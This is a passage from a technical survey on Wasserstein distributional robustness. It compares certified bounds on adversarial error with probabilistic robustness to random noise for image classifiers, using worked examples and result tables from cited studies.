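A certificate for a different radius therefore needs a different transport penalty. Larger radii need smaller penalties, and with these, gradient ascent on a neural network may miss the global maximum and return a value too low to serve as a certificate.

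Sinha and colleagues plot the certificate for synthetic data and MNIST next to an estimate of the worst-case loss on the test set. The curves almost meet near the radius the adversary reached in training, and the certificate stays above the estimate at other radii. Both plots leave out the sampling term. On MNIST, the inner problem was not strongly concave for some images, even with the penalty used in training, so the plotted value is not fully guaranteed.

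The sampling term is the main obstacle to a useful bound. For a model with d weights trained on n images, it grows like √(d/n). With ten million weights and 50,000 images, √(d/n) is about 14, which is far too large even before including the constants and the size of the loss. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical applications. As an alternative, they apply the dual formula to the test set alone. This removes the sampling term, but the result covers only perturbed versions of those test images.

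### A test set for a fixed network

For a network that is already trained, the bound does not depend on the number of weights, provided the test images played no part in training or choosing the network. For zero-one loss, the robust error rate depends only on the distribution of the inputs' distances to the nearest error. By the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), for t of at least log 2, the share of the population within a given distance of an error exceeds the share of the n test images by at most √(t/2n), simultaneously for all distances.

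The average of max(0, 1 − λd^p) in the dual formula can't exceed its value on the test set by more than the same amount. Therefore

$$R_{\rho,p}(P^*)\le R_{\rho,p}(P)+\sqrt{\frac{t}{2n}}$$

for every radius and every finite order simultaneously. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the extra term is 1.5 percentage points, whether each image has 784 values or 3,072.

The remaining difficulty is computing the robust error rate of the test set. An attack may overestimate an image's distance to the nearest error, so a certificate requires a proved lower bound on that distance. The greedy calculation can use each image's lower bound in place of its distance.

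### Certificates from the slope of a network

For surrogate losses, the Lipschitz bound R(P) + ρL is also a certificate. Its value depends on the estimate of L, the steepest slope of the loss. Multiplying together each layer's largest stretch factor is fast but usually gives a very loose estimate.

An earlier version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, under a different title, focused on better estimates of a network's steepest slope. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same units are active, and the pattern of active units determines its slope there. The steepest slope over these patterns is often much lower than the product over layers. To certify a risk, the calculation must include every region that a moved input could enter. For networks with smooth units, the earlier version uses the slope along directions in which the input moves off to infinity. Its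 main experiments report accuracy under attack rather than certificate values, so they don't show how tight the certificates are.

A bound on robust cross-entropy also bounds the robust error rate. When a network misclassifies an input, it gives the right label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or 0.693. Dividing the certificate by 0.693 therefore gives a bound on the error rate. For example, if a network has an average cross-entropy of 0.05 and a slope of at most 10 in the maximum norm, then at ρ = 8/255 its robust cross-entropy is at most 0.364 and its robust error rate is at most about 52%. The bound can therefore be weak when the slope is large, even if the average loss is small.

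### From a pointwise bound to a distributional one

Verification methods often provide a bound on the pointwise error rate at a single distance r. This also gives a bound for a Wasserstein ball. Take any transport plan within the budget ρ^p. If an input is misclassified after the move, either it moved farther than r or it was within r of an error to begin with. The share of inputs within r of an error is the pointwise error rate at r. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its average, and here it shows that at most a share (ρ/r)^p of the inputs can move farther than r. So for zero-one loss and every r > 0,

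$$R_{\rho,p}(P)\le R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{r}(P)+\Big(\frac{\rho}{r}\Big)^p.$$

In the ten-point example at order 2 and radius 1, the exact robust error rate is 50%. The bound depends strongly on r:

| Distance r | Pointwise error rate | Allowance for longer moves | Markov bound | Dual formula at price 1/r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 30% | 25.3% | 55.3% | 50.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 50% |
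| 3.99 | 60% | 6.3% | 66.3% | 54.3% |

The Markov bound is never tighter than the dual formula with multiplier 1/r^p. Both add (ρ/r)^p, but the dual formula counts an input at distance d ≤ r as 1 − (d/r)^p of an error, while the Markov bound counts it as a full error. However, the Markov bound needs only the fraction of inputs within distance r, while the dual formula needs a lower bound on each input's distance.

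The bound is useful only if ρ is well below r. Suppose a verification method proves that the pointwise error rate at r = 8/255 is at most 45%. If ρ = 2/255, the robust error rate is then at most 51.25% at order 2 and 70% at order 1. If ρ = 8/255, the bound exceeds 100% at every finite order.

### Shifts that occur without an adversary

Bounds for an adversary also apply to ordinary changes in the data, as long as the changes are small enough. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) use this in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* to study models trained on one distribution, such as the output of a simulator, and used on another. They bound the adversarial risk from the training data alone, by counting the training points that affect the solution or have a surrounding region that the model doesn't fully handle.

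Campi and colleagues tested it on flight data from a remotely piloted model aircraft that NASA flew into stalls. The task was to predict a band for the lift coefficient from two angles that describe the aircraft's orientation to the airflow. They trained on 1,350 points from 12 flights and tested on other points from the same flights and on 4 new flights. They placed an ellipsoid around each point to reflect the typical variation between flights. One predictor used only the original points, and the robust one also used 15 points on the surface of each ellipsoid.

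| Predictor | Half-width of the band | Errors, same flights | Errors, new flights | Upper bound on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.127 | 1.36% | 1.92% | 12.0% |
| Robust | 0.150 | 0.20% | 0.34% | 2.93% |

The bounds were six times the error rates on the new flights for the ordinary predictor and almost nine times for the robust one. They count a point as an error if any position in its ellipsoid falls outside the band, and a new flight rarely moves a point to such a position. The bounds are still low enough to be useful, as the problem has only two inputs and the engineers knew roughly how much flights differ. Campi and colleagues limit each point's movement separately, as in a Wasserstein ball of order ∞, but they also let the lift coefficient change.

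A mild shift in images can be large in one norm and small in another. Monteiro and Loubes prove that, in the order-2 Wasserstein distance with Euclidean distances between images, the smallest shift that changes the average brightness of a set of images by a given amount adds the same amount to every pixel. An increase of Δ moves each image with d colour values by Δ√d. For CIFAR-10 images and Δ = 0.01, which is 1% of the full range, this distance is 0.55 in the Euclidean norm but only 0.01, or about 2.6/255, in the maximum norm.

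A Euclidean radius of 0.55, the size of a 1% change in brightness, is already too large for a strong guarantee. In the earlier version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, order-2 attacks at radius 0.5 reduced the accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network from 95.54% to 66.73%. An order-2 certificate at radius 0.55 therefore cannot guarantee this network more than 66.73% accuracy, though the brightness change would probably make little difference to it. The pointwise risk gives a better bound for this change, which moves every image equally and so has the same Wasserstein distance at every order. At order ∞ and radius 0.5, the network kept 84.97% accuracy under a standard attack.

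Small changes in position move a picture farther in both norms. If a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels high slides one pixel to the right, twenty pixels change from white to black and twenty from black to white, so the picture moves by 6.3 in the Euclidean norm and by 1, the maximum possible, in the maximum norm. If every picture in a data set slides like this, matching each one with its original gives only an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, because another matching may give a smaller value. But a radius near these values is useless for a certificate.

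The slow rate for high-dimensional samples also makes it difficult to measure the distance between two real data sets. Even when nothing has shifted, the measured distance can be large because the images in one sample have no near neighbours in the other. Summary statistics avoid this problem but give only lower bounds. For example, if the average brightness of two sets of CIFAR-10-sized images differs by 0.01, their Wasserstein distance under the Euclidean metric is at least 0.55 at every order. Paired data, such as photographs of the same scenes from the old and the new camera, can give an upper bound because the pairs define a transport plan.

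## Comparison with robustness to random noise around each input

Many everyday disturbances, such as the noise a camera sensor adds to a picture, are random and not chosen to cause errors. Per-input probabilistic robustness specifies a distribution for such noise and measures how often a classifier fails under it at each input. It involves no Wasserstein ball and no adversary, and it can rank two classifiers in the opposite order from the robust risk.

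### Two ways to count failures under noise

Let h be a classifier and let δ be random noise with a stated distribution ω. For an input x with label y, the failure probability is

$$f(x,y)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big],$$

and the per-input probabilistic robustness is 1 − f. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, credit Webb and colleagues with the first formal definition, in 2019. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, counts how often the answer stays unchanged instead of how often it is correct. Under that version, a classifier that always answers "7" is perfectly robust, so the definition with the correct label compares better with the robust error rate.

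The failure probabilities of many inputs can be combined in two ways. The noise-averaged error is the mean of f over the data. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, instead set a tolerance τ and count the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds it:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[f(x,y)>\tau\big].$$

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs fail half the time and the rest never fail. The noise-averaged error is 0.5%, the same as if all 1,000 inputs failed 0.5% of the time. With τ = 1%, the tolerance form gives 1% in the first case and zero in the second.

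| Measure | What the evaluator fixes | Who chooses the perturbation | How inputs interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-averaged error | Noise distribution | Chance | Each input has its own noise, and the results are averaged |
| Tolerance form | Noise distribution and τ | Chance | Each input passes or fails by itself |
| Wasserstein robust error, finite order | Radius, order and ground norm | An adversary | All inputs share one budget |

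### A transport plan as a choice of noise

The definitions are closer than the table suggests. With labels fixed, a transport plan states where the weight of each input goes, and this amounts to a noise distribution for each input. The robust risk of finite order p is therefore

$$R_{\rho,p}(P)=\sup_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot|x,y)}\big[\|\delta\|^p\big]\le\rho^p.$$

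With zero-one loss and one fixed ω, the expression after the supremum is the noise-averaged error. The adversary, however, may choose a different ω for each input.

If the noise never moves an input by more than ε, it satisfies the constraint at ρ = ε for every order. The noise-averaged error is then at most the robust error at that radius. The tolerance form obeys the same bound. An input with f above τ has at least one misclassified position within ε, so it already counts as an error under the pointwise adversary. Therefore

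$$\mathbb{P}\big[f>\tau\big]\ \le\ R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\varepsilon}(P)\ \le\ R_{\varepsilon,p}(P).$$

If the noise has no maximum length, the pointwise step fails, but Markov's inequality still gives a bound. Let m = (𝔼‖δ‖^p)^{1/p} be the noise's radius. The share of inputs with f above τ is at most the noise-averaged error divided by τ, which is at most R_{m,p}(P)/τ. For τ = 1%, this bound is 100 times the robust error at radius m, so it is useful only if that error is well below 1%.

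In high dimensions, m is also very large. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25 in each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image moves the image by about 0.25 × √3072, or 13.9, in the Euclidean norm, while the usual attack radius is 0.5. Pairing the noisy images with different originals hardly shortens the distance, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the line between any two images. A ball of radius 13.9 is too large to be useful because, at order 2, the robust error is 100% for every classifier whose root-mean-square distance to error is at most 13.9.

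For a linear classifier with two classes, a much smaller radius suffices. Only the noise component perpendicular to the decision boundary can change a prediction, and its standard deviation is 0.25. Removing the rest of the noise leaves every prediction the same, so the noise-averaged error is at most the order-2 robust error at ρ = 0.25. The same argument gives a radius of 0.5/√3072, or 0.009, for noise of length exactly 0.5 in a random direction. It does not prove these bounds for deep networks, whose decision boundaries are curved.

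### Two classifiers that the definitions rank in opposite orders

A low noise-averaged error does not guarantee a low robust error. One example has inputs with 3,072 coordinates, a linear boundary, and noise that moves each input to a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius 0.5 around it. The coordinates are unbounded to keep the calculation simple.

Classifier A gets every input right, and every input is 0.05 from the boundary. The noise has length 0.5, ten times that distance, but its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.009. The noise causes an error only if this component exceeds 0.05, which is 5.5 standard deviations and has a probability of about 1.4 in 100 million.

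An adversary who knows the direction of the boundary needs to move each input by only 0.05. At order 2 and ρ = 0.5, the budget is 0.25, and moving every input by 0.05 uses 0.0025, or 1% of it. The robust error is therefore 100%.

Classifier B also classifies every input correctly, but 1% of its inputs are at distance 0.001 from the boundary and the other 99% are at distance 10. Moving the near inputs across the boundary uses almost none of the budget of 0.25, and the rest is enough to move another 0.25/10² = 0.25% of the data across, so the robust error is 1.25%. Under the noise, each near input is misclassified about 46% of the time, because the noise is almost as likely to push it across the boundary as not.

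| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-averaged error | 1.4 in 100 million | 0.46% | A |
| Share of inputs failing more than 1% of the time | 0% | 1% | A |
| Pointwise error, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 1% | B |
| Order-2 robust error, ρ = 0.5 | 100% | 1.25% | B |
| Order-1 robust error, ρ = 0.5 | 100% | 6% | B |

At order 2, A has the lower robust error for radii below about 0.005, and B has the lower error for larger radii. Under the pointwise adversary, the switch happens at ε = 0.05. Random noise and the adversary therefore rank A and B the same way when the adversary's radius is small enough, but a radius of 0.5, the length of the noise, is far above that range.

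Robey and colleagues describe the geometry behind the example. For a linear boundary, the positions where noise causes an error form a cap of the sphere or ball around the input. Keeping the failure probability at or below τ means keeping the boundary at least as far away as the base of a cap with probability τ. The tolerance form therefore equals a pointwise error rate at a much smaller distance. With noise of length 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions, the distances are:

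| Tolerance τ | Distance to the boundary that the input needs |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.021 |
| 0.1% | 0.028 |
| One in a million | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.5 |

Even a tolerance of one in a million requires less than a tenth of the distance that complete protection requires. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with normally distributed inputs. If the length of the noise stays fixed while the dimension d grows, the gap between the lowest achievable error under any positive tolerance up to 1/2 and the lowest achievable average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. With zero tolerance (τ = 0), the gap need not shrink. In this model, a positive tolerance therefore removes most of the extra error that robustness adds, but it gives up protection against an adversary who knows the direction of the boundary.

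### Noise and attacks on trained networks

Trained networks show the same reversal. Robey and colleagues train a network to do well under most noise rather than all of it. Their algorithm draws random perturbations of each training image and minimises the average loss over the worst fraction τ of them. This average is a conditional value-at-risk over the perturbations of a single image, whereas Ho-Nguyen and Wright apply the same measure to the distances to error of a whole data set.

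They tested networks on CIFAR-10 with noise spread evenly over changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, and with a projected gradient attack under the same limit:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy averaged over noise | Images correct under at least 99% of the noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
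| Probabilistic (Robey and colleagues) | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically trained network is the best of the three on both noise measures but has the lowest accuracy under attack. The ordering of the risks implies that its Wasserstein robust accuracy at ρ = 8/255 in the maximum norm is at most 0.71% at every order.

On MNIST, the probabilistically trained network and an adversarially trained one score almost the same on the noise test. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the first classifies 98.54% of the images correctly under at least 99% of the noise, and the second 98.34%. Under attack, their accuracies are 26.03% and 94.45%, respectively.

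Noise-averaged error is easier to estimate reliably than robust error. One random draw for each of 10,000 test images estimates a noise-averaged error of 5% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, for any network. An attack's estimate of the robust error has no comparable margin of error.

The tolerance form is harder to estimate because it needs a failure probability for each image. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that nobody can verify it from a finite number of samples, so evaluators also need a confidence level, which needs its own justification. Suppose an evaluator tests for τ = 1% by drawing 100 perturbations of an image and accepting at most one failure. An image that fails 2% of the time passes this test about 40% of the time. Very small tolerances are harder to verify, because if m draws produce no failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence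 only that the failure probability is below about 3/m. Confirming by plain sampling that an input of classifier A fails as rarely as it does would take about 200 million draws.

Zhao lists better methods for rare failures. One is multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their probabilities. Other methods bound the failure probability by propagating the uncertainty through the layers of the network.

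### The worst noise in an allowed set

The noise distribution is the weak point of all these measurements, since engineers rarely know it. Most studies use Gaussian or uniform noise for convenience. Wang and colleagues replace the single distribution with a set of allowed distributions, all confined to radius ε, and take the lowest probability of a correct answer over the set:

$$\inf_{\omega\in\Omega}\ \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot|x)}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

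The result is at most the probability for any one distribution in the set Ω. It is at least the pointwise adversarial accuracy, because an input with no misclassified position within ε stays correct under any noise. If Ω contains every distribution, including those that always give the same perturbation, the adversary can put all the probability on a position that causes an error. Robustness then equals pointwise adversarial accuracy, which is also the Wasserstein robust accuracy at order ∞.

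Wang and colleagues add that the worst noise stays strictly weaker than the adversary if all the allowed noise has a density and the harmful perturbations have zero volume. The zero-volume condition is unlikely to hold for most trained networks. If the misclassified positions near an image fill even a tiny region, noise spread evenly over that region has a density and still causes an error every time. A limit on how concentrated the noise can be is therefore needed to keep it weaker than the adversary.

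In the experiments, a small neural network, the generator, chooses the parameters of a mixture of Gaussian distributions that produces the noise. The method draws a low-resolution perturbation from the mixture, enlarges it to image size and squeezes it into the allowed range. The generator trains for 50 epochs on training images that the classifier gets right, and then produces noise for test images. The generator may depend on the image, its label, both or neither.

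The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a mixture of seven distributions. Each value is the percentage of correct answers among the test images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Perturbation | Up to 4/255 | Up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Fitted noise, the same for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
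| Fitted noise, depends on the label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Fitted noise, depends on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Fitted noise, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| Projected gradient attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

All the fitted values lie between the uniform and adversarial ones, as the theory requires. The same is true for all twelve combinations of four network types and three data sets that Wang and colleagues tested at 16/255. In those tests, the values for fitted noise were 8 to 42 points below those for uniform noise, and the values under AutoAttack were at most 0.02%.

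But the rows for fitted noise do not follow the theory. Noise that is the same for all images is a special case of noise that may depend on the image, so the worst image-dependent noise must be at least as harmful, as Wang and colleagues prove. In the table, the image-dependent noise does less harm at every radius, so the training must have stopped short of the worst case. The paper's conclusion that stronger dependence consistently lowers the result does not match these numbers.

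The fitted values are therefore upper bounds on the robustness in the definition, and Wang and colleagues note that a finite mixture can only overestimate it. The overestimate can be large. When they generated label-dependent noise at full resolution, without the enlarging step, accuracy at 16/255 fell from 64.88% to 36.92%. Reported accuracies such as 65% or 76% therefore reflect the noise generator as much as the classifier. They left the full-resolution version out of the main experiments because its training was unstable and used far more computation.

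The limit on the noise matters too. Under mild motion blur, the ResNet-18 keeps 73.65% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10, compared with 76.29% under the noise fitted to both image and label. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures are 33.78% under blur and 53.20% under the fitted noise. Motion blur can change a pixel by more than the limit of 16/255, so it lies outside the set of allowed noise, and the method is conservative only for noise in that set.

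Adversarial training narrows the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 keeps 99.84% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 95.59% under fitted noise and 51.53% under AutoAttack.

### Averaging over perturbations or sharing a budget

Another scale between random noise and the adversary keeps the noise distribution fixed and changes how the losses are averaged. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the measure

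$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}\Big],$$

where q runs from 1 to ∞. At q = 1 it is the noise-averaged loss. A higher q gives more weight to the perturbations with the highest losses, and at q = ∞ only the highest loss counts. For noise that is uniform over a ball and a loss that varies smoothly, this is the pointwise adversarial risk.

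For zero-one loss, the inner expression is f^{1/q}, which is easy to compute for the two classifiers above:

| q | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 in 100 million | 0.46% |
| 10 | 16% | 0.92% |
| 100 | 83% | 0.99% |
| ∞ | 100% | 1% |

The ranking changes between q = 3 and q = 4. Rice and colleagues measured a similar change in trained CIFAR-10 networks, using cross-entropy and noise of up to 0.03 in the maximum norm:

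| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Projected gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The ordinary network has the lower loss at q = 1 and the higher loss from q = 10 on. Even at q = 1,000, its loss is far below the loss the attack finds. This is plausible because the worst perturbations take up a minute share of the volume in so many dimensions. If that share f were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the factor f^{1/q} would be 0.1 at q = 100 and about 0.8 at q = 1,000.

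The values for large q are hard to estimate. With 500 random draws per image, the estimate for the ordinary network at q = 1,000 was 1.216. Rice and colleagues got 4.991 with a sampler that follows the gradient of the loss towards harmful perturbations, so the true value could be even higher.

The exponent q and the Wasserstein order p are easy to confuse, since setting either to ∞ gives the pointwise risk. The exponent q acts on the perturbations of one input, and the results are then averaged over inputs with equal weight. The order p sets how freely the adversary can shift its movement budget from one input to another. For classifier B, the inputs at distance 10 contribute nothing at any q, because no noise of length 0.5 reaches an error. At p = 2 they contribute 0.25 percentage points, because the adversary has budget left after moving the near inputs.

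Raising q strengthens the test, and raising p weakens it. For a nonnegative loss and noise confined to radius ε, with p and q at least 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{\omega}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\|\ell\|_{\omega,q}\big]\ \le\ R^{\mathrm{adv}}_{\varepsilon}(P)\ \le\ R_{\varepsilon,p}(P),$$

where ‖ℓ‖ with the subscripts ω and q stands for the inner expression of Rice and colleagues. Their scale approaches the pointwise risk from below as q grows, and the Wasserstein scale approaches it from above as p grows.

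### Which guarantee suits which threat

Zhao links worst-case robustness to security, where someone looks for an input that fails, and probabilistic robustness to reliability, where engineers must keep the failure rate acceptably low. For example, an emergency shutdown system in a nuclear plant has a required probability of failure per demand. A noise-averaged error can help estimate that probability if the noise distribution matches the real one. A robust error of 100%, like that of classifier A, doesn't measure how often such a system would fail in ordinary use.

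Wasserstein bounds of finite order suit problems where some inputs change much more than others, such as the faulty scanner in the earlier example. Because they guarantee only a population average, they cannot replace a tolerance for each input.

| Threat | Suitable measure | What someone must know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of a known kind | Noise-averaged error | The noise distribution |
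| Random noise of a known kind, where no single input may fail often | Share of inputs with failure probability above τ | The noise distribution and an acceptable τ |
| Random noise of an uncertain kind | Worst noise in an allowed set | Which distributions belong in the set |
| An attacker who can change every input up to a fixed limit | Pointwise adversarial risk (order ∞) | The limit ε and the norm |
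| An attacker with limited total effort, who can concentrate it on a few inputs | Wasserstein robust risk of finite order | The budget, the order and the norm |
| A new population close to the old one | Certificate for a finite-order Wasserstein ball | An upper bound on the distance between the populations |
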